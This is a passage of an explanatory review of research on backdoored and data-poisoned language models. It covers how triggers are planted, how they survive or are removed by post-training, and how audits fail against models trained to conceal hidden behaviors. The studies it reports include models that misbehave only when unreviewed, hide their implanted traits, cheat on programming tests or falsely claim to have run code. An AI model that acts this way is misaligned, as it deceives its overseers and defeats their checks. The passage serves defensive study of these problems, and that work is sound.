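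The researchers also tried training on good conduct as a separate, later stage, which is closer to what a developer does after pretraining. They finetuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but after all 10,000 conversations the finetuned model still gave them to 0.41% of questions with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it.

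So general training left some conditional misbehavior in place, as expected under premise 3. But GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to 25% of questions with the same cue, so training on the later conversations probably removed most of the problem. Premise 3 would be harder to defend if such training always worked this well.

A remedy can also introduce its own trigger. In inoculation prompting, a developer who suspects that some training examples show bad behavior adds an instruction asking for that behavior. The developer hopes the model will learn to misbehave only when told to. One test mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without the added instruction called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when the prompt used the same formatting as the 90 questions. When trained with the instruction,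 seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers.

When the researchers put the added instruction in the test prompt, however, the models almost always called themselves Hitler. In some models, an instruction with the opposite meaning had a similar effect. In a separate experiment, a differently worded instruction worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. A developer who uses this method therefore needs to test the model with many variations of the added instruction.

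All of these experiments used finetuning, in which the harmful examples made up a much larger share of the data than a seeder could supply in pretraining. The researchers also knew which cues to try. The results are good evidence that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave in a narrow context, but they don't show how often scattered web pages would cause this.

### Clean examples that strengthen a trigger

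Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison when it should dilute it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. Although such lists contain no words, training a second copy on them can pass on the first copy's habits, an effect known as subliminal learning.

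A model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar but clean lists that an uninstructed copy had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the first name and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone produced no German answers, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

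Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments without subliminal learning. The table shows how often the planted trait appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Planted trait | Trained on poisoned examples only | Trained on a mixture with clean lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic bird names (Qwen3-8B) | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, under an instruction that invites it (Qwen3-8B) | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
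| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labeled 7 (small image classifier) | Other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The researchers' explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the poisoned data alone can't show which of them the trait belongs to. A simple regression model makes this concrete. Let the predicted strength of the trait be

$$\hat y = w_{\text{task}} \, x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} \, x_{\text{trigger}},$$

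where each $x$ measures how strongly a feature is present and each $w$ is a learned weight. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that every poisoned example has $x_{\text{task}} = 3$, $x_{\text{trigger}} = 1$ and $y = 1$. Any weights with $3w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$ fit these examples perfectly. If training prefers small weights, it settles on $w_{\text{task}} = 0.3$ and $w_{\text{trigger}} = 0.1$. An ordinary question that contains the trigger but not the task then gets a prediction of only 0.1.

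Clean lookalikes have $x_{\text{task}} = 3$, $x_{\text{trigger}} = 0$ and $y = 0$. Fitting them forces $w_{\text{task}}$ to zero, so $w_{\text{trigger}}$ must rise to 1, and the prediction for the same question also becomes 1. Although the clean examples contain no trace of the trait, they strengthen the backdoor by ruling out the other explanation of the poisoned examples.

A pretraining corpus may supply this contrast without any effort from the seeder. For Kuldoja, accurate English pages about the town's water would serve as the clean lookalikes. However, most of a corpus is unrelated to any given seeded claim, and unrelated data weakened the effect in these experiments but did not eliminate it. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how many clean ones there were.

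The timing of the clean data also matters. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples in a single round of finetuning, whereas post-training comes after the model has read the seeded text. When Dubiński and colleagues put their clean conversations in a later stage, conditional misbehavior fell sharply, so Clarke and colleagues' finding doesn't imply that ordinary post-training makes backdoors stronger. It matters more for how developers check data. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of documents by training a small model on that batch alone might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the documents are harmless.

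### Correcting the behavior without its trigger

The idea that post-training can't remove hidden behavior owes much to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that backdoors can persist through standard safety training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Sleeper Agents* also found supervised finetuning for alignment to be the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models. The 2025 paper is best known for its count of how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs, but an appendix tests how well a backdoor survives alignment training.

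The backdoor in this test made a model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. German stood in for harmful output, so the researchers built "alignment" data that taught the model not to answer in German. The data paired German questions with English answers and never contained the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired the backdoor in finetuning, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With at least 100, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time, though the rate did not reach zero.

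They also planted the backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, by resuming its pretraining from a checkpoint halfway through. Training on 2,000 alignment examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost 0%, with or without ordinary instruction training beforehand. A developer could have built this data without knowing the trigger or even that a backdoor existed, as long as it wanted the model to stop producing German.

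The gradient account suggests why this worked. A backdoored model has to recognize the trigger and produce the behavior, and it may produce the behavior with components it already uses for other purposes. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from another language-switching backdoor, whose trigger activated largely the same components that normally determine the output language. Training against German answers in one setting would therefore also affect German answers in another.

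However, a model trained this way would answer German speakers in English, which is acceptable in an experiment but not in a product. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have been an easy case. The researchers think OpenAI's finetuning service probably changed only a small number of weights, which would have made the backdoor easier to undo.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues finetuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, then continued finetuning only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 examples, the trigger almost never worked. This is another counterexample to the literal claim that post-training cannot override what the developer doesn't know about. But the researchers had added the backdoor by finetuning a model that already refused harmful requests, so ordinary training may have mostly restored those refusals. This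 result doesn't show how to remove the pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which survived clean post-training.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can leave a backdoor working if the training examples don't contain its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then finetuned the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, without the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests on which the backdoor worked fell from 84% to 58% when the trigger was an inserted string, from 93% to 88% when it was a literary style, and from 78% to 24% when it was a sentence structure.

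This result differs from Souly and colleagues', probably because this model already refused almost every harmful request when the trigger was absent, so the refusal examples taught it very little. Pythia and GPT-3.5-turbo presumably still answered German questions in German before the alignment training, so every example contradicted their existing behavior.

Iwahana and colleagues solve this problem by making the model misbehave on purpose. Their defense has two steps:

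1. The developer plants a second backdoor with the same effect as the suspected one, using a trigger that the developer chooses.
2. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this chosen trigger.

The model complies with these requests when the second step begins, so the refusal examples now have something to correct. If the unknown backdoor produces compliance in a similar way inside the model, the training should weaken it too. To check this, the researchers compared how each trigger changed the model's internal activations. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1. The similarity was about 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a string and a literary style.

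The defense reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate on harmful requests from 55%–93% to at most 7% across all three types of trigger in the three main models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two steps used 200 examples of the planted behavior and 200 corrections, plus 200 ordinary refusals to keep the model from becoming generally unsafe. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. It also removed three unknown backdoors at once and worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters, though the researchers ran each experiment only once.

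This method requires the developer to know what the backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a backdoor that made the model insult the user, the unknown backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests mostly survived. Its success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and did not fall in Mistral. A developer who guesses the wrong behavior could find that its own trigger no longer works and wrongly assume that the model is clean.

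In another test, closer to a seeded belief, the unknown backdoor made models give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Llama's accuracy with the trigger was 2%. After the researchers planted and removed a second backdoor that also caused wrong answers, accuracy with the trigger rose to 70.5%, about the same as without it. But the unknown backdoor had suppressed an ability that the model still had, whereas a model that has read only the false version of a story has no correct answer to recover.

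### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

Bouger and colleagues looked at whether removal carries over between different behaviors. They planted backdoors with eight effects in models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families:

- switching to French or German
- turning positive or negative in tone
- writing only in uppercase or lowercase
- producing one of two fixed sentences

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue the text normally after its trigger, and measured the effect on the others.

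In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removing the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove this way. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, and removing one didn't reliably remove the other. In a control run, the researchers trained on the same kind of web text without triggers, and all the backdoors kept working. This run lasted only 20 steps, so it doesn't contradict the finding that much longer clean training can erase a backdoor.

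The researchers also tested Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either backdoor also removed the other, and removing a lowercase backdoor that the researchers had added later weakened both of them. This is the most relevant result for seeding because the unknown backdoor came from the original pretraining run rather than from brief additional training.

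To explain which backdoors disappeared together, the researchers compared how each removal changed the model's internal activations. Removing one backdoor also suppressed another when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the second backdoor directly. In the Qwen and Llama models, the average rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the second backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95. But a developer can't use this distance to predict what will happen to an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires removing that backdoor first.

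Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, as a kind of vaccination. In principle, developers could do this without knowing what a seeder had planted. But all eight triggers in the study had the same form, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strange three-word sequences. Ignoring such sequences would not help against a trigger such as the Estonian language.

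The two papers also differ on how far removing one behavior also removes another. Iwahana and colleagues saw little effect when the behaviors differed, while Bouger and colleagues saw a strong effect for some pairs and almost none for others. A developer that relies on this method should therefore plant a behavior close to the one it fears, since success with a different behavior seems to be partly luck.

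### What knowing the trigger adds

A developer that has found the trigger can make a more precise correction. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights without further training. It takes the average difference between a layer's activations on prompts with and without the trigger, and adjusts it slightly to get a direction $b$ associated with the backdoor. It then changes the layer's output matrix $W$ so that the layer no longer adds anything along $b$.

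Removing this direction alone made a model less safe, because it overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one test, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, takes the part $u$ of the backdoor direction that lies outside them, and replaces the matrix with

$$W' = W - \frac{u \, (b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

This makes $b^\top W'$ zero without changing the layer's output along the four refusal directions. With a further correction for the effects of editing earlier layers, the increase in harmful responses fell to about 6 points.

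The researchers compared NEEDLE with other defenses on six backdoors in each of two small models. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked.

| Defense | Requires the trigger | Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Finetuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Finetuning that keeps activations similar from layer to layer | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
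| Suppressing components that artificial backdoors use, then finetuning | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Finetuning on ordinary prompts with the trigger added | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The best result without the trigger was 5.0% on Gemma, but the model also lost about 15% of its performance on standard benchmarks and gave more harmful responses. The same method did much worse on Qwen. Kim and colleagues did not test Iwahana and colleagues' second-backdoor method, so their table doesn't show that removing a backdoor well requires its trigger.

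Finetuning with the known trigger left at most 1% of the planted insults and refusals, but 84% to 92% of the attacks that made a model insert a secret key into computer code. The training prompts were general instructions with the trigger added, whereas the model had learned that backdoor on requests for code. The developer had the right trigger but probably too few prompts in which the behavior could appear. Similarly, knowing that Kuldoja's problem appears in Estonian helps little if none of the Estonian training prompts mentions water.

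### Removal without detection in theory

Computer scientists have proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Cryptographic work from 2022 showed that, in some models, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, unless the tester can break standard encryption. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to this problem and compares removing undetected backdoors to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

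The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, a user can pick a random number $u$ and ask for

$$P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big).$$

The two random shifts cancel, so the result is $x + y$ if all three calls are correct. That happens at least 55% of the time, since the chances of error add up to at most 45%. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

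Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models that classify inputs or predict numbers. Their definition of security requires the cleaned model to be practically independent of anything the attacker did. Let $f$ be the suspect model and $\mathcal{G}_f$ the distribution of cleaned models that the defense produces from it, which is a distribution because the defense uses random numbers. There must be a fixed "ideal" distribution $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$, chosen without reference to $f$, such that

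$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{G}_f, \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}) \le \mu(s)$$

for every $f$ that is accurate enough on average. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The bound $\mu(s)$ shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the security parameter $s$ grows.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an efficient defense of this kind exists. The inputs must be lists of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, with every list equally likely. The true answers must be close to a $\tau$-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree. Any function on such lists is a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which multiplies some of the values together. The function is $\tau$-heavy if every non-zero weight has size at least $\tau$. The suspect model must also be accurate, with a mean squared error of at most a constant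 times $\tau^2$.

The proof uses the fact that a model this accurate must include every large weight, since leaving one out would make it too inaccurate. A known algorithm can therefore recover the list of relevant parity functions from the suspect model, whatever else the attacker has done to it. The defender then discards the model's own weights and estimates new ones from a fresh sample of correct answers. Similar theorems cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, where the defender calculates the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs.

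The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest sample, but has to assume that the truth has the required structure and that the attacker can't influence it. The paper also shows that no such defense can work for every possible distribution of inputs and answers.

Language models don't fit these assumptions. Prompts are not uniformly random lists of signs, and developers lack a trustworthy sample of correct answers for obscure claims. The worst mismatch is in how facts relate to each other. If a program adds correctly most of the time, its answers about other numbers determine what $x + y$ must be, but a model's correct answers about 10,000 other companies don't determine whether Dunmarrow Pumps recalled a pump in 2019.

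The theory may still help with triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues' method queries a model on typical-looking inputs, where it is mostly right, rather than on inputs close to a suspicious one, where an attacker can corrupt every answer. Rewording an Estonian question about Kuldoja's water would likewise keep producing the false answer, but translating it into ten other languages and comparing the answers might expose the problem. For the Dunmarrow recall, the model would probably give the same false story in every language. This is only an analogy, and the theorems don't guarantee that comparing translations would work.

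### When the kind of behavior is enough

The argument's fourth step is that developers can reliably override only what they have identified. These experiments suggest that for conditional behavior, identifying a *kind* of behavior, such as complying with harmful requests, is often enough. Developers don't need to know the trigger or even have evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor. But they do need either prompts on which the model shows the behavior or a way to plant the behavior themselves so that they have something to correct.

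Planting and removing a backdoor as a precaution works best for behavior that is wrong in every context. A developer can list many such behaviors in advance, including leaking private instructions and running programs from unknown servers. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents makes them run programs from unknown servers, so even a developer that didn't know its trigger could plant and remove a similar one. Nobody has yet reported trying this on their models.

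Iwahana and colleagues point out that a language model's possible outputs are practically unlimited, so a seeder can choose a behavior that the developer didn't think of. They suggest that the developer plant and remove several backdoors together, but warn that this could make the model less useful. Both their paper and Bouger and colleagues' paper leave open whether an attacker who knew about the defense could design a backdoor to survive it.

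False facts are harder to correct this way. A developer can't train a model never to call tap water unsafe, because in some towns it is. To correct the belief about Kuldoja, the developer has to know the particular claim, but might not need to know that the problem appears only in Estonian. The developer could train the model to repeat the warning whenever a made-up word appears, then train it to give the correct answer instead. The mathematics experiment gives some reason to think this approach could work, but no one has tested it on an individual false fact.

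The original claim is therefore too broad. Developers can sometimes use post-training to counter a conditional behavior without knowing that it exists or what triggers it, if they correctly guess what the behavior is. For a conditional false belief, they usually have to guess the false claim itself.

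## How developers look for seeded beliefs, and what they miss

If a developer usually has to know about a false claim before it can correct it, targeted override can only correct claims that have been detected. Developers and outside researchers have three main ways to look for seeded beliefs: they can test models on the claims of known campaigns, search the training corpus for suspicious text, or audit the model without looking for a particular claim.

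### Testing models on a known campaign's claims

Researchers who follow a campaign collect the false stories it has published, write questions based on them, and count how often chatbots repeat the stories. The results depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask and what they count as repetition.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. A month later *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. The paper criticizes NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

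The figure was about 70% in the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The report tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, with web search, on contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. That figure includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning attached. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated the claim as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude.

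A single answer is weak evidence of whether a model holds a seeded belief. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village, the answers ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to presenting it as settled fact.

Even a carefully measured rate doesn't show where a claim came from. In the Latvian election study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, AI assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian-language answers but only 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. A successful seeder writing in Russian might produce the same pattern, but the researchers attribute it mainly to retrieval, and several details support them:

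- The rate in Russian varied widely between assistants, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on an Estonian blog that monitors propaganda. It was 57.5% for Gemini but 20% for Google's AI search summaries, although both products come from the same company.
- Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing two Russian state outlets. A change to its search or filtering system could easily do that.
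- Exposure to hostile sources did not rise as the election approached, as one might expect from a coordinated campaign.
- The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most came from openly Russian institutions and media.

A model can also cite a hostile source without believing a falsehood. Claude, for example, cited Russia's election commission when describing how Latvian elections work, but the models' answers to factual questions that the researchers could check were mostly accurate. The study did not fully investigate whether propaganda had entered the models' training data, so it doesn't rule out seeded beliefs.

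Differences between languages can also come from training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) present six studies, including pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. They argue that governments' control of the media already affects what models say through their training data. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes one test, in which the researchers asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's main language. The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favorable to those in power than the answer in English. Most of this is probably not seeding, since governments mainly control their media to influence people. But it means that a gap between languages, like the one in the invented example of Kuldoja's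 tap water, could come from either retrieval or the weights.

### Switching search off

The simplest way to separate these causes is to ask the same model the same questions with and without web search. With search off, the model can draw only on its weights and the prompt.

| False claim with search off | False claim with search on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The model learned the claim in training, and search does not correct it |
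| Present | Absent | The model learned the claim, but search results correct it |
| Absent | Present | The claim comes from retrieved pages |
| Absent | Absent | Neither source produces the claim on these prompts |

To tell whether an answer came from training, the tester has to control search directly. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the researchers left each chatbot free to search or not, because ordinary users rarely change such settings (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Additional methodological details appendix*). That makes the test realistic, but it cannot cleanly separate retrieval from training. Discarding answers that contain links would not solve the problem, because a chatbot may search without citing anything. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

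Blocking particular sites is a weaker substitute. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. Yet the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before (10 times in one condition and 13 in the other). Other websites may have repeated the claims, or the model may have learned some of them in training. The sample of 34 answers per condition could also have been too small to detect a real difference.

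Dates can also help show whether a claim came from a model's weights. Reports that Russia had captured the village appeared in July 2026, and Mistral repeated them in answers dated August, almost certainly too soon for them to have entered its weights.

A false answer with search off still isn't proof of seeding. If someone asks when Dunmarrow Pumps recalled its irrigation pump, a model with no training data about the company may give a year because the question assumes there was a recall. The tester should ask the same question about similar companies that nobody has lied about. If the model gives false recall dates for them just as often, the Dunmarrow answer is probably made up too. Even if the model did learn the false claim from its training data, the source may have been an honest mistake on a website.

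### Searching the corpus

A developer can look for the seeded text itself. If it already suspects the Dunmarrow story, it can search its corpus for the company's name and check how many pages mention a recall, when they appeared and whether they share an origin. Forty pages that all appeared within a month and cite no regulator would be much better evidence of seeding than any answer from the model.

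Outside researchers rarely have a company's corpus, so they search public web archives instead. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for known influence operations in Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use for pretraining. The lab then tested whether a version of Llama 3.1 405B without post-training had learned the text, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest.

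The archive contained at least 17 copies of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the article almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta, which developed Llama, filters its data before training and may have removed those pages. A group of websites linked to Chinese public relations firms failed because their pages load text with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run, so the crawler mostly saved empty pages.

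Finding a text in a web archive therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on it. A model that can't complete the text may still have learned the claim from many differently worded pages without memorizing any of them. Completing the text doesn't prove that the model believes the claim either, since it could recite the RT article and still answer correctly when someone asks about the laboratories.

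All of these searches began with a list of known sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) does this on a much larger scale, using 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries. It found that these outlets supply a substantial share of web data in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. A list of outlets lets a developer remove or examine everything they publish without checking individual claims.

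At least one developer has filtered its training corpus with lists of known disinformation sites and sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). The developer also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects and most of the remaining text on those subjects reflects the state's position. Topic filtering can remove false claims that nobody has identified, but it presumably also removes some accurate pages.

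No such list would include the people who wrote about Dunmarrow, since diffuse seeders can publish on ordinary sites. *Layer of Truth* points out that existing general-purpose filters target obvious problems such as spam and toxicity and are not designed to catch plausible statements that contradict established facts. An invented recall is even harder to catch, because there may be no established fact in the corpus for it to contradict.

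### Auditing a model with no claim in hand

Auditing starts from the model's behavior rather than a campaign or corpus, so it could in principle find seeded content that nobody suspected. To measure how well it works, researchers need models with known hidden behaviors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*.

Each model has one of 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others, such as skepticism toward particular AI laws or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain subjects. The researchers implanted every behavior in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed the behavior.

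Many models readily admitted their behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. They used either supervised finetuning on answers that revealed nothing, or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted up to ten guesses about its implanted behavior. A run succeeded if any guess matched that behavior. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

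| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a second model writing varied contexts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a second model writing varied starts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
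| Reading summaries of standard automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools generated many different prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools overall. The honesty tool did harm partly because it led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

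Agents often had useful evidence but failed to guess correctly. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the automated test summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, the hidden behavior was cheating on programming tests. A tool for examining the model's internals pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

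### Why seeded text may be easier or harder to find

Agents found behaviors implanted through documents more easily than those taught by demonstration. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models taught not to confess through supervised finetuning, compared with 22.2% on demonstration-trained models taught not to confess through KTO. Having the model continue raw text worked especially well on document-trained models, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% for the two kinds of training against confessing.

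This is encouraging, because seeded text also consists mostly of documents. A model trained on documents may produce similar text when it continues raw text, and an auditor can read it. Seeders on the open web also have no obvious way to thoroughly train a model against confession, as was done with some of these models, making them so hard to audit.

Other differences make seeded text harder to find. The AuditBench models had just trained on tens of thousands of documents about a single behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow finetuning may leave traces that make a behavior easier to detect than one with more diffuse origins. In a web-scale corpus, seeded pages would be a tiny fraction of the text, so random continuations would rarely resemble them. The AuditBench documents also described the behavior explicitly, whereas stories about assistants that resent correction can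 teach a model to do the same without any mention of that effect.

The largest problem in finding seeded beliefs is recognizing them. An auditor who reads in a model's output that Dunmarrow recalled a pump in 2019 has no reason to check the claim, because it looks like an ordinary business fact. The same auditor would know something was wrong if the output promoted Russia's interests.

Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to this case by asking models to identify facts that finetuning had implanted in them. The models rarely did so in a single answer, but often did when an auditor asked follow-up questions. Asking the models whether they had any surprising beliefs also worked well, mainly because of quirks in the training documents. The researchers advise people who build such tests to check that the generated documents don't describe the claim as surprising. A seeder who wrote dull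 trade notices about the recall would leave no such clue.

The auditors in both studies knew there was something to find. The AuditBench agent was told in its instructions, and again in later messages, that researchers had planted a behavior. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had recently learned true or false information through finetuning. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop an unsuccessful search.

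AuditBench's main test also included no clean models, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one. Even a successful run could contain nine wrong guesses. If agents always made ten guesses and each successful run contained exactly one correct guess, only about 6% of guesses made with the best tool would be right. The researchers could pick out the right guess because they knew the answer, but a developer would have to investigate all ten.

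### Measuring how easily a model learns the behavior

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for a behavior that developers already suspect. The method trains the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behavior while updating only a small, random share of the trainable parameters, usually 3 to 25%. If the model already has the behavior in some hidden context, this limited training should be enough to make it appear everywhere, while a model without the behavior should need more.

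Let $e(M_{t,p}, D)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows the behavior in dataset $D$ after $t$ training steps with a share $p$ of its parameters free to change. The researchers compare it with the result of training all of them:

$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p}, D)}{e(M_{t,1}, D)}.$$

A value near 1 means limited training worked almost as well as full training. It is informative only when compared with the value for a model that lacks the behavior, or for other behaviors the same model lacks.

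In the first test, five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks, which did not use this trigger, could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Limited training on 5% of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviors. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviors. All seven had learned their behavior from demonstrations and then gone through KTO, the combination that the AuditBench agent found hardest to audit. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their behavior clearly.

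The method also worked on a behavior nobody had planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for both of the other behaviors.

This auditor works without the trigger, but it needs a suspected behavior to test for. In these tests, the researchers already knew which behavior each model had, though in one experiment they tested each of the five Qwen3-8B models for all five hidden behaviors, and the method identified the right one in four of the models. They haven't established how often it raises false alarms or misses a real behavior, and it doesn't reveal the trigger.

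A developer could train copies of its model on English warnings about the water in many towns and see whether they learned the Kuldoja warning unusually easily. Nobody has tested this method on individual facts, and the developer would still need to have thought of Kuldoja, so the method seems more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a seeded claim.

### Questioning a copy that hides less

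In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) use distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", in this case the suspect model. They then put their questions to the student instead of the teacher. They hoped the student would learn the teacher's hidden behavior faster than its tendency to conceal that behavior, and would therefore be easier to audit.

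The teachers were the 14 AuditBench models that learned a hidden behavior from documents and learned through supervised finetuning not to confess it. Each teacher answered ordinary chat prompts, and its student, a copy of the original Llama 3.3 70B, was trained on those answers. The table shows how often teachers and students revealed the hidden behavior under three system prompts.

| How strongly the system prompt encouraged disclosure | Teachers | Students |
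|---|---|---|
| Least | 4% | 16% |
| More | 7% | 40% |
| Most | 22% | 65% |

The student figures are each student's peak during training, because some students later learned to hide the behavior too. Removing every training answer that visibly showed the behavior made no significant difference. The students evidently picked up the behavior mostly through subliminal learning, which can happen even when models train on lists of numbers.

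One test is closer to a real audit than AuditBench is. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three random answers from a model, without a list of possible behaviors, and allowed it to conclude that nothing was hidden. Under the system prompt that most encouraged disclosure, Claude identified at least the topic of the behavior in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with teachers. However, every teacher in this comparison had a hidden behavior.

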